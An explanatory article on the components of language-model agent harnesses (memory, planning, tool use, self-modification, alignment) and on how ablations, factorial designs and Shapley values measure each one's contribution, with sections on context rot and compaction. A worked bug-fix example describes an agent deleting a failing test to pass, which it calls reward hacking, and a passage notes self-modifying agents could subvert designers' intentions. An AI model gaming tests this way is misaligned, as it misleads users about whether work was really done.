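# The components of language-model agents: memory, planning, tool use, self-modification and alignment as separate bottlenecks

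## What an agent harness is and what its parts do

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by calling a large language model repeatedly. After each call, the program carries out the action the model proposed, such as running a command or opening a web page, and includes the result in the next call. The best-known agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can take a bug report, search a code repository, edit files and run tests without a person directing each step.

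The harness (or scaffold) of a language-model agent is the software around the model that builds its input, executes its actions, stores state and determines when to stop. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model coupled with a harness, and ask whether the model, the harness or the fit between them limits its performance. The same question applies to each part of the harness. A component is a part of the system with its own function, which engineers can change or switch off while the model stays fixed. The bottleneck is the component whose improvement would raise the success rate most if everything else stayed the same.

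### What the model supplies

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and produces text by sampling one token after another. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting a very large body of text. Post-training then trains the model further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. This can include reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

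A trained language model needs a harness because of two limits. Its context window caps how much text it can take in per call. It is also stateless, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) notes, so nothing carries over from one call to the next. A model that processed a file a minute ago has no record of it unless a program puts the file, or a note about it, into the next input.

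### The agent loop

Most harnesses run some version of the loop described in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains the observations and actions so far. *ReAct* extended this standard setup by enlarging the set of actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so that the model could also produce a "thought" $\hat{a}_t$. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, and is only added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. This helps a stateless model considerably, because a plan written at step 3 is still in the input at step 10.

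ReAct's first results were uneven. Yao and colleagues put a few hand-written examples into the prompt of Google's PaLM-540B. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without lookup. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains. In its experiments, success in tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, and even swapping in synonyms could disrupt the result. This criticism applies more to the prompting method than to the loop, which does not depend on worked examples.

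The loop needs very little code. The agent class of mini-SWE-agent, a harness from the team behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench, takes about 100 lines of Python. According to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), it queries the model, extracts a command from the reply, runs it, and sends the output back to the model, repeating until the task is complete. Its only tool is bash, a standard command line. Each command runs in a separate process, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. The history is "completely linear", meaning that each step adds to the messages the model receives and the harness doesn't otherwise edit them.

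The task in the tutorial *minimal agent* is a ValueError in a file called main.py, which we will assume reads a price list. The harness builds the first input from its general instructions, a description of the command line and the user's request. The model replies with a sentence of reasoning and a command that runs main.py. The harness executes the command and captures an error showing that the function parse_price cannot convert "1,299" to a number. This exchange is tool use, and it can fail if the model issues an invalid command or the harness returns garbled output. The harness then adds the command and its output to the history, which serves as the agent's memory. On the second turn, the model issues a command that prints the code of parse_price, and the harness returns the text.

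Planning appears on the third turn. The model writes that it will remove commas inside parse_price, because patching only the line that crashed would leave other callers broken, and it searches the repository for those callers. On the fourth turn it makes the edit and runs the tests. One fails because it requires the function to reject "12,99", where the comma is a decimal sign. The model could change the function to accept commas only before groups of three digits, or it could delete the test. Deleting it would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Alignment concerns both which option the model chooses and whether the harness lets it edit test files. Suppose the model corrects the function on the fifth turn and the tests pass. On the sixth it issues the command that marks the work as finished, and the stopping rule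 ends the run. If the tests had kept failing, a limit on steps, time or cost would have ended it.

An agent modifies itself only if a change it makes lasts beyond the run. Some harnesses load a file of project instructions, such as AGENTS.md, at the start of a session. If the model adds a line there about how to run the tests, later runs start from a different prompt. One could equally call that line a memory, so the boundary between memory and self-modification is not sharp.

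Commercial harnesses do more on each turn. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists checks a harness can make before running a tool call: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user must approve the action, and whether the file path is inside the workspace. Such a harness also clips long outputs and summarizes older history, a step known as compaction.

### A formal definition

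Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a controlled comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, define a harness as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$, which run a model $m$ on a task $x$. The run begins in a state $s_0$, and each turn has three steps:

1. $C_h$ selects the context, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$: the instructions, tool descriptions and history that go into the next call.
2. The model samples an action $a_t$ from its response distribution, $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$.
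3. $U_h$ executes the action, which yields an observation $o_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. The notation $U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x)$ stands for a probability distribution over the two, since the same action need not always have the same result.

The harness evaluates $T_h(s_t)$ before each turn and continues the run while the value is 0. In mini-SWE-agent, $C_h$ simply passes on the whole history, and $U_h$ runs one command and appends the output.

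The ReAct notation has a context but no separate state. Here the state holds the history, the files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget, and $C_h$ may pass only a small part of it to the model. The difference between state and context hardly matters on a six-turn bug fix, but when a task produces more text than the context window can hold, $C_h$ has to leave something out, and a poor selection can make a capable model fail.

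Memory, planning and tool use do not map one to one onto the three procedures. Wang and colleagues built an experimental harness in which they could switch off individual mechanisms. Switching off summaries, or the display of a current plan, changes both what $C_h$ builds and what $U_h$ keeps. Hiding the tools behind a search function changes both the tool descriptions in $C_h$ and the routing of calls in $U_h$. Components that share procedures can easily affect one another.

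### Dividing the system into components

Sumers and colleagues based their division, CoALA, on the cognitive architectures of earlier AI research, which were programs that imitated human cognition with explicit rules and separate memory stores. CoALA has four kinds of memory. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision, episodic memory holds its past experience, and semantic memory holds its knowledge of the world and of itself. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's own code. Actions are either external, such as a command or a message to a person, or internal. The internal actions are retrieval (reading from long-term memory), reasoning (updating working memory) and learning (writing to long-term memory). The agent runs in a repeating decision cycle in which it proposes actions, may evaluate and compare them, and executes one. In these terms,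 ReAct has no long-term memory and no step that compares candidate actions.

Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, who argues that system design is the next bottleneck for agents, starts instead from harnesses in use. Gu writes performance over a horizon $H$ as

$$P_H = \Phi(R, M, C, S, O, G),$$

where $R$ is the reasoning of the underlying model, $M$ the memory store, $C$ the constructor of context, $S$ the layer that routes work to tools and subagents (helper agents with a narrower job), $O$ the orchestration loop, and $G$ verification and governance. The formula is a way of sorting ideas and predicts nothing. $\Phi$ has no closed form, and Gu states that the factors are "not strictly orthogonal".

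These six are practical choices because engineers can change, switch off or measure each of them while keeping the same model. Separability is a stronger property, since it requires that the effect of changing one component not depend on the state of the others, and Gu gives examples where it fails. A better model can compensate for a noisy context, and a cleaner context can compensate for a weaker model, so $R$ and $C$ are the hardest to separate. Adding skills without adding verification makes progress faster but less reliable. Gu considers memory and governance the easiest to isolate, because stored records and audit trails exist independently of any single model call. These are design judgements, not measurements, and the one about memory seems optimistic. A store may be easy to isolate, but whatever it returns must still pass through the context to be useful.

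The two schemes differ most in how they treat learning and governance. CoALA treats learning as an ordinary action and has no module for governance, though it warns that writing to procedural memory is much riskier than writing to the other stores, since new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Gu makes governance one of the six factors and separately discusses how agents change over time. Guo and colleagues list two other schemes, one with six parts and one with seven layers, alongside their own six "runtime responsibilities". They also note that developers increasingly train planning and tool use into the model itself, which shifts the boundary between model and harness.

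Most of what these schemes name fits under five headings.

| Part | What it does | Nearest match in CoALA | Nearest match in Gu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps information and brings it into the model's input | Working, episodic and semantic memory; retrieval | Memory store, context constructor |
| Planning and reasoning | Breaks the task into steps and chooses the next one | Reasoning, decision cycle | Model reasoning, orchestration loop |
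| Tool use | Acts on files, programs, websites | External actions | Routing to tools and subagents |
| Self-modification | Makes lasting changes to prompts, tools, code or weights | Learning that writes to procedural memory | Outside the six factors |
| Alignment | Keeps behaviour in line with what users and developers intend | No module | Verification and governance, in part |

Memory, planning and tool use act within a run, so a researcher can switch one off and compare success rates. Self-modification changes the other parts, and its benefit or harm appears in the agent's later work. Alignment is a requirement on the whole system. A permission check is a component that can support it, but an agent can pass every check and still finish a task in a way its user would reject.

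### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes three terms that researchers often use interchangeably: "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory". A task's horizon is the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Context length is the number of tokens that a model and the software serving it can accept in one call. A system has long-term memory if information available at one step or session remains available at a later one.

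Long tasks, large context windows and long-term memory can each occur without the others. A harness can carry a long task through a short context window if it keeps summarising or discarding old material, though this risks errors. An assistant that stores a user's preferences between short, unrelated requests has long-term memory but never faces a long task. A model with a huge context window has no long-term memory if nothing carries over between sessions, so a larger window may not help an agent that loses its notes when a session ends.

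Chen and colleagues also distinguish the horizon of a task from the time horizon of an agent, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. They use "coherence" to mean that an agent's actions stay consistent with one goal and one evolving plan. They use "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, with the harness surrounding it, whereas Wang and colleagues define the agent as the model and the harness together. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a new harness makes a new agent even when the model is the same.

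### Common harnesses and benchmarks

Harnesses range from minimal to elaborate. mini-SWE-agent is little more than the loop and a command line. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. According to Real Python, it comes with a "Plan" agent, which can analyse code but not change it, and a "Build" agent with all tools enabled. Claude Code is Anthropic's closed-source coding harness. According to Gu, it loads standing project instructions at the start, searches the repository for more information as needed, and delegates some work to subagents with their own context windows and permissions.

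Much of the evidence on these systems comes from two coding benchmarks. One, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a larger collection of real software issues. Human annotators checked that these tasks had clear descriptions and correct tests. The benchmark's maintainers run all models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, to compare them on equal terms. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data as reasons for dropping the benchmark.

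*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a larger job, which is to write a new program that behaves the same way as an existing one. The agent gets the working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. The benchmark has 200 tasks, with a median of 770 hidden tests each, and the agents ran in mini-SWE-agent for at most 1,000 steps and six hours. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully solved a task, though newer models have since done better. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475, so the number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how many the task requires.

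## How the contribution of each component is measured

Researchers measure a component's contribution by changing it while keeping the model and tasks fixed, then comparing success rates. They can remove the component from a complete harness, add it to a minimal one, or test every combination of components. When components affect one another, these methods produce different estimates for the same agent.

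All of them use marginal contribution, which is the change in performance when a component joins a particular set of others. Let $v(S)$ be the success rate of an agent whose active components form the set $S$. The marginal contribution of component $i$ to that set is

$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

A hypothetical agent succeeds on 10% of tasks with neither tools nor memory, 40% with tools alone, 10% with memory alone and 60% with both. The marginal contribution of memory is therefore 0 percentage points without tools and 20 with them, because an agent that cannot act has little useful information to remember.

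### Removing one component

An ablation switches off one component of the full system and reruns the evaluation. In the example, removing tools lowers success by 50 points and removing memory lowers it by 20. These losses sum to 70 points, more than the 50 points gained by adding both components, because each removal also eliminates the gain that requires both.

*Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports a typical set of ablations for a harness that keeps updating a memory and a graph of workflow states. The full system averaged 83.09. It scored 77.34 without the memory and 79.50 without the graph. The score fell most, to 73.38, when the researchers used a generic procedure to update the memory and graph instead of the system's own. This last test compares the two procedures and doesn't measure the effect of having no update procedure.

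*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an ablation result holds only for the configuration tested. For example, retrieval may help only when a summarizer compresses its output. Removing retrieval from the full system would then show a benefit that a developer might not get by copying the retrieval module into a harness without a summarizer. Ablation can also understate a component's value when another component duplicates it. If a plan file and a running summary hold the same information, removing either one barely lowers performance, so both look dispensable even though the agent needs one of them.

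### Adding one component to a minimal harness

Added separately to the bare agent in the example, tools add 30 points and memory adds nothing. The sum is 30, less than the joint gain of 50. This method shows a developer what to add first, but it undervalues any component that depends on another.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested four families of harness features on machine-learning engineering agents, implementing them all in a single codebase so that only the feature under test varied. The most valuable feature was a coding-agent environment. Once the agent had that and more autonomy within it, additional harness features gave no statistically significant advantage. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, cites results for an evolved harness in which long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2, while the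 system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3.

Effects of two or three points are hard to tell from chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis showing that, on the same benchmark, it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Most of the component results below come from fewer runs than that.

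### Testing every combination

A full factorial experiment runs all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ components. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) uses this design for an agent that translates mathematics into the formal language Lean. The agent has three tools (a translation model, compiler feedback and search), which makes eight configurations. Each additional component doubles the number of configurations, so some researchers run only a chosen fraction of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components using eight of the 16 possible configurations, selected so that the average effect of one component is not mixed up with the interaction between two. With this selection, some of the pairwise interactions cannot be told apart from each other.

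*Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how agent harnesses evolve, measures the interaction between two changes, A and B, as

$$I = (S_{AB} - S_0) - [(S_A - S_0) + (S_B - S_0)],$$

where $S_0$ is the score of the original harness, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores with one change, and $S_{AB}$ is the score with both. If $I$ is zero, the effects simply add up. For tools and memory in the example, $I$ is $50 - (30 + 0) = 20$ points.

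In real harnesses, the interaction between changes can be positive or negative. In one coding case in *Beneath the Surface*, the two changes scored 69.1 and 68.0 separately, below the original 69.9, but 72.6 together, so $I$ was +5.4. In a case with more general tasks, one change scored 34.4 alone but only 32.6 when combined with the other. The combination scored higher than either change alone in six of eight cases.

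A factorial experiment gives many marginal contributions for each component. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the earnings of a team, averages them into one number. Imagine switching on the components one at a time, in every possible order, and recording what component $i$ adds when its turn comes. The average over all orders is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

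where $N$ is the set of all components and $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Two components can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. Tools add 30 points if they come first and 50 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 40. Memory adds 0 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 10. Shapley values always sum to the total gain from the full set, here 50 points.

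| Method | Tools | Memory | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to the bare agent | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Removing from the full agent | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The Shapley value divides the credit consistently, but it does not show how one component's contribution depends on the others. In the example, memory adds 0 points without tools and 20 with them, yet its Shapley value is 10. A developer with the bare agent should add tools first, because memory is worth adding only once the agent has tools.

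A module's contribution can also be measured by changing the model that runs it, instead of switching the module off. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the Shapley formula to agents with modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. By default, a small model, Llama 3 8B, ran every module. The researchers then substituted the model under test in all 16 combinations of modules, from none to all four. The resulting values measure how much each module gains from a different model, but they cannot show whether the agent needs the module at all. This method is arguably better for finding a bottleneck, because it tests the effect of improving a part rather than removing it.

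### Liu's test of 32 subsets

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It answered 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Liu scored HotpotQA by F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1, and GSM8K by the fraction correct. Liu also ran the 32 subsets on HotpotQA with the 70B version of Llama, and smaller selections with Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study tested 118 configurations in total.

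The Shapley values for Llama 8B were:

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use contributes the most to the score on both benchmarks, and planning lowers the score on average. On HotpotQA, the 95% confidence interval for planning's effect is −0.055 to −0.003, which barely excludes zero.

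The full set of five components was never clearly the best. On HotpotQA, tools alone averaged 0.233 over ten random seeds (repeated runs that differ only in their random numbers), 32% higher than the full set's 0.177 (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, the best subset was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which scored 0.43 against 0.24 for the full set, but this comparison used only one seed. Liu calls this effect cross-component interference.

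The interference appears to fade in more capable models. On HotpotQA the best subset beat the full set by 32% with Llama 8B, 19% with Llama 70B and less than 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, for which every configuration scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.072 at 8B and raised it by 0.072 at 70B. This trend is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gap at 70B isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), and the Haiku result comes from eight configurations and one seed. Comparing the full set with the best of many alternatives is also biased, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The ten-seed result at 8B is much more reliable, and it remains just significant without the seed in which Liu first saw the effect.

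#### Additive on average

Liu also asked whether the components act independently. A statistical model that gives each component a fixed effect, regardless of which others are present, explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding terms for pairs of components lowered the $R^2$ of predictions for left-out configurations from 0.872 to 0.748. Liu concludes that practitioners can assess each component's value independently.

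That conclusion is too strong, because the fit comes mostly from one component. Whether an agent has tools accounts for about 86% of the variance in Liu's scores. Subsets with tools averaged 0.204 and subsets without them 0.043. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the command for submitting an answer was in the tool instructions, so agents without tools didn't have it. Fixed effects for the other four components explain only about two fifths of the remaining variance.

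A component's effect can also change sign depending on which other components the agent has. Structured reasoning lowered the score of an agent with tools alone by 0.068, but raised the score of an agent with tools, planning and reflection by 0.094. The second figure rests on one seed, in which the agent with all four components scored 0.254. Its average over ten seeds was 0.170, so this reversal may be largely noise. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection is more consistent. In an agent that already has tools, $I$ for this pair is positive both on the single seed (+0.126) and on the ten-seed averages (+0.045). The two seem to work better together than their separate effects suggest, though how much better is uncertain.

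Liu warns developers against greedy selection, which adds whichever component helps most and stops when none does. According to the paper, a greedy search on GSM8K would stop at tools alone, with a score of 0.22. But the search would continue, because adding reflection to tools raised the score to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning to those two gave the best result. Greedy selection can fail in principle, for example if two components help only as a pair, but the GSM8K results are not an example of such a failure.

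#### What the components were

Nearly all the components in this experiment are short pieces of prompt. Planning is a 295-character instruction to plan before each action. Memory is a 302-character instruction to track facts and missing information, with no external store. Runs ended after at most four steps, so a plan or notes had little time to help. Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, the models are small or date from 2024.

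The results also depend on the prompts' wording. When Liu rephrased the prompts, tools alone still beat the full set in all three versions, but the rankings of configurations agreed only weakly between versions (correlations of 0.14 to 0.49). In a preliminary test, even the order of the blocks in the prompt made a substantial difference. The negative value for planning was therefore measured for a particular instruction, given to a small model on a very short task, and is weak evidence about a planning system in a coding agent that works for a hundred steps.

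### NanoHarness: adding parts to a coding agent

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested components on longer work with stronger models. They built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with optional parts, and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each run could take up to 300 steps. The optional parts were:

- A tool registry with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files.
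- Planning, in the form of a to-do list of at most ten items that the harness shows to the model and reminds it to update.
- Skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as diagnosing a failed build. The prompt lists them, and the model loads the full text when it wants it.
- Context compression, which moves long outputs into files, trims old messages and, if necessary, summarizes the history.
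- General subagents, with roles taken from the stages of software development, such as architecture design and test generation.
- Task-specific subagents for studying the behaviour of the original program, comparing the new program with it, and reviewing the submission.

The baseline scores were 42.88 for Qwen and 45.14 for DeepSeek. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Addition to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
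|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Tool registry | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Skills | Gain | Larger gain than for Qwen |
| Planning | Small gain | Small gain |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The value for tools and Liu's value measure different things. Mini-SWE-agent already has a command line, so the 4.57 points are the benefit of adding four more structured tools, whereas Liu compared having tools with having none. Planning also differs because the harness here stores the list and puts it back into the prompt, so the small gain from planning doesn't contradict the loss Liu found.

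Subagents helped only when their roles fitted the task. Both general and task-specific subagents made the agents call tools more often. General subagents raised the number of calls by 51% for Qwen and 83% for DeepSeek but lowered the score, so more tool calls alone cannot explain the gains from task-specific subagents. Hu and colleagues attribute those gains to better exploration. With the plain harness, Qwen tended to run the original program either far too often or hardly at all before writing its own version. On one task it ran the original 133 times and passed 24.68% of the tests, whereas with the full NanoHarness it ran it 43 times and passed 68.17%. On another task, the number of runs rose from 3 to 45 and the pass rate from 61.74% to 75.18%. The task-specific roles suit ProgramBench closely and may help less elsewhere.

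Compression cut the text going into the model by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, and lowered both models' scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression discarded requirements and debugging details that the agent still needed. The agents also took far fewer steps (an average of 62 instead of 104 for Qwen), so part of the loss may come from finishing too early.

The full NanoHarness scored higher than any component added alone and came within about two points of the commercial-style harnesses OpenCode and Claude Code. Its gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains from tools and task-specific subagents, which is 10.48 points for Qwen and 8.00 for DeepSeek. This is limited evidence that the components interfere with each other, because the full harness also includes components that lowered scores when added alone. Including the loss from compression reduces the sums to 5.62 and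 4.15, below the full harness's gain. Without exact figures for planning, skills and general subagents, it is not possible to calculate how far the full gain differs from the sum of all the separate effects. Hu and colleagues tested each component alone and all of them together, but did not test the full harness with one component removed. That test would show whether compression still lowers scores when subagents do some of the work in separate contexts.

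### Compatibility between modules

A component may fail because it doesn't suit the part that uses its output. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which modules for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action exchange data in fixed formats, so a researcher can replace one without rewriting the others. The main test was DeliveryBench, a simulation in which the agent works as a food courier. It has to choose orders, meet deadlines and keep its scooter charged, and its score is hourly profit.

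The basic memory in this framework is a list of recent steps. MemoryBank, a more elaborate memory, combines past trajectories with summaries and general lessons. The results below cover two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and three ways of reasoning: ReAct, chain of thought (writing out reasoning before choosing an action) and Plan-and-Solve (writing a plan, then following it).

| Reasoning method | 9B, basic memory | 9B, MemoryBank | 27B, basic memory | 27B, MemoryBank |
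|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.64 | 7.49 | 18.57 | 34.70 |
| Chain of thought | 12.62 | 19.48 | 25.62 | 41.71 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 20.91 | 15.69 | 19.42 | 34.73 |

The same memory module helps all three methods (ReAct, Plan-and-Solve and chain of thought) with the 27B model, but with the 9B model it helps only chain of thought and harms the other two. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of mixed memory as the safest default, which matches the results for the larger model much better than those for the smaller one. Their results for GPT-5 mini are harder to use because the text and the detailed table disagree. In the text, adding MemoryBank to ReAct raises the result from 8.54 to 30.67, but in the table it lowers the result from 12.64 to 7.49. The table's profit figures for GPT-5 mini are also identical to those for Qwen 9B.

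One case study suggests how a mismatch between memory and planning can arise. An agent using Plan-and-Solve had a memory that replayed whole earlier prompts, including the instructions and the map. With four minutes left to deliver an order, it calculated that the ride to the restaurant would take 3.7 minutes and set off without counting the delivery leg, which needed almost four minutes more. In a similar situation, an agent whose memory held short summaries correctly calculated the charging and travel times and planned to deliver well before its deadline. Two episodes cannot establish the cause, but a memory that fills the prompt with repeated text could plausibly interfere with planning.

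Training also affects how well components work together. Chen and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen model on DeliveryBench with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and separately with SUPO, which also made the model summarize its history every eight actions and continue from the summary. With ReAct and basic memory, the two trained models earned about the same, 5.62 with GRPO and 5.83 with SUPO. Replacing the basic memory with one that maintains a short sheet of lessons lowered the GRPO model's earnings to 5.02 and raised the SUPO model's to 8.27. A model that has practised working from summaries seems better able to use a memory that supplies them.

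These profits are averages over only three runs, and the framework's other tests are smaller still, with seven to ten tasks each, so one task can change a success rate by ten percentage points or more. The exact sizes of the effects are therefore uncertain. Even so, the experiments with all three systems suggest that engineers can change components separately and that access to suitable tools helps in most settings. The effects of memory, planning and reflection are only partly separable because they depend on the other components, the model and the task, so a claim that one of them is the bottleneck needs to specify those conditions.

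## Memory within one task: context windows and compaction

In a minimal harness, the model's input is the whole history of the task, which grows with every tool call. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, on a set of software tasks. Most of these tokens are presumably repeats, because each call reads the history again. If every turn adds $d$ tokens, a run of $n$ turns reads about $d\,n(n+1)/2$ in total. For 8 million tokens over 154 turns, $d$ would be about 670 and the final history about 103,000 tokens.

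At the same rate, a run of 400 tool calls would produce a history of about 268,000 tokens. It would overflow a 200,000-token window, the size in several recent open models, at around the 300th call. With no limit on the window, the model would process about 54 million tokens over the run. Claude Fable 5's million-token window postpones the overflow, but the total number of tokens processed still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

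### Context rot

Agents often get worse well before the context window is full. A model's accuracy can fall as its input grows, even when the input contains the information it needs. This is called context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85%.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, looked for the problem in real search tasks. They ran four open models with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three sets of questions that take many searches to answer. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch use the live web, while BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. The agents worked in a plain ReAct loop for at most 100 turns, usually with five repetitions. A judge model sorted the runs by how they ended, and its labels matched those of human annotators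 on 98.7% of a sample of 300.

Accuracy dropped sharply as runs grew longer, and the models usually stopped long before they filled their context windows. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 answered 33.8% of questions correctly. In 58.2% of runs, it either gave up or submitted a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it. Hard questions produce long runs, which explains part of the drop, but the models also quit on questions that they answered correctly in most other attempts. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching reduced the share of runs that ended in these two ways only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

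Agents quit more often as runs grew longer and as the share of failed steps rose. This problem is broader than context rot in the strict sense, because an agent that is still searching may not have the information it needs in its input. Simple lookup can still work on a very long input. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long. The model judged whether a given address was on the list with an error rate of 2%.

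### Ways to shrink the input

Xia and colleagues also compared seven ways of shortening the history. The table shows BrowseComp results, in percent, for six of them. "Quit" means the agent gave up or gave a wrong answer it had doubts about, and "unfinished" means it reached a limit without answering.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B: correct | Quit | Unfinished | GLM-4.7: correct | Quit | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
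| Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| Drop all tool output except the last, at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 33.6 | 10.2 |
| Keep only the last 3 turns in full | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 5.8 |
| Keep the last 3 turns, and summarize at 32,000 tokens | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 44.6 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 1.4 | 41.6 |
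| Summarize every 10 turns | 46.6 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 44.0 | 0.2 | 48.8 |
| Give subtasks their own context | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 44.0 | 3.8 | 42.6 |

Every method raised accuracy, by 8 to 19 points. The methods mainly change what the model sees of its own past, so these gains are better evidence that the accumulated history was causing agents to quit than the correlation with length is. The agents also made 1.7 to 2.7 times as many tool calls, and many runs that would have ended in quitting ran out of turns instead. Most differences between the methods are only a few points, about the size of the variation between repetitions.

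#### Dropping old tool output

The simplest remedy is to delete old tool output but keep the model's own reasoning and commands. OpenCode can do this, and Claude Code compresses large outputs before summarizing. The agent loses the exact text of the old results, which matters when a later step depends on a detail that the model never wrote down. It can often recover the detail by opening the file or page again, but this takes time.

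A harness can also choose what to drop based on its role in the work rather than its age. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) had the agent label each stretch of work as exploration or action, and name the exploration each action relied on. When the history exceeds its budget, the harness removes completed actions first, since their effects survive in the edited files. It removes exploration only after removing the actions that relied on it.

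GPT-5.4, with a context budget of 80,000 tokens, worked through the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session of 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. Because the tasks are independent, this mostly shows that leftover context from earlier tasks did little harm to accuracy. It does not test whether the agent retained information that later work needed. With a budget of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy was similar, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent re-explored code that the harness had dropped from its context.

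#### Summarizing at a threshold or fixed interval

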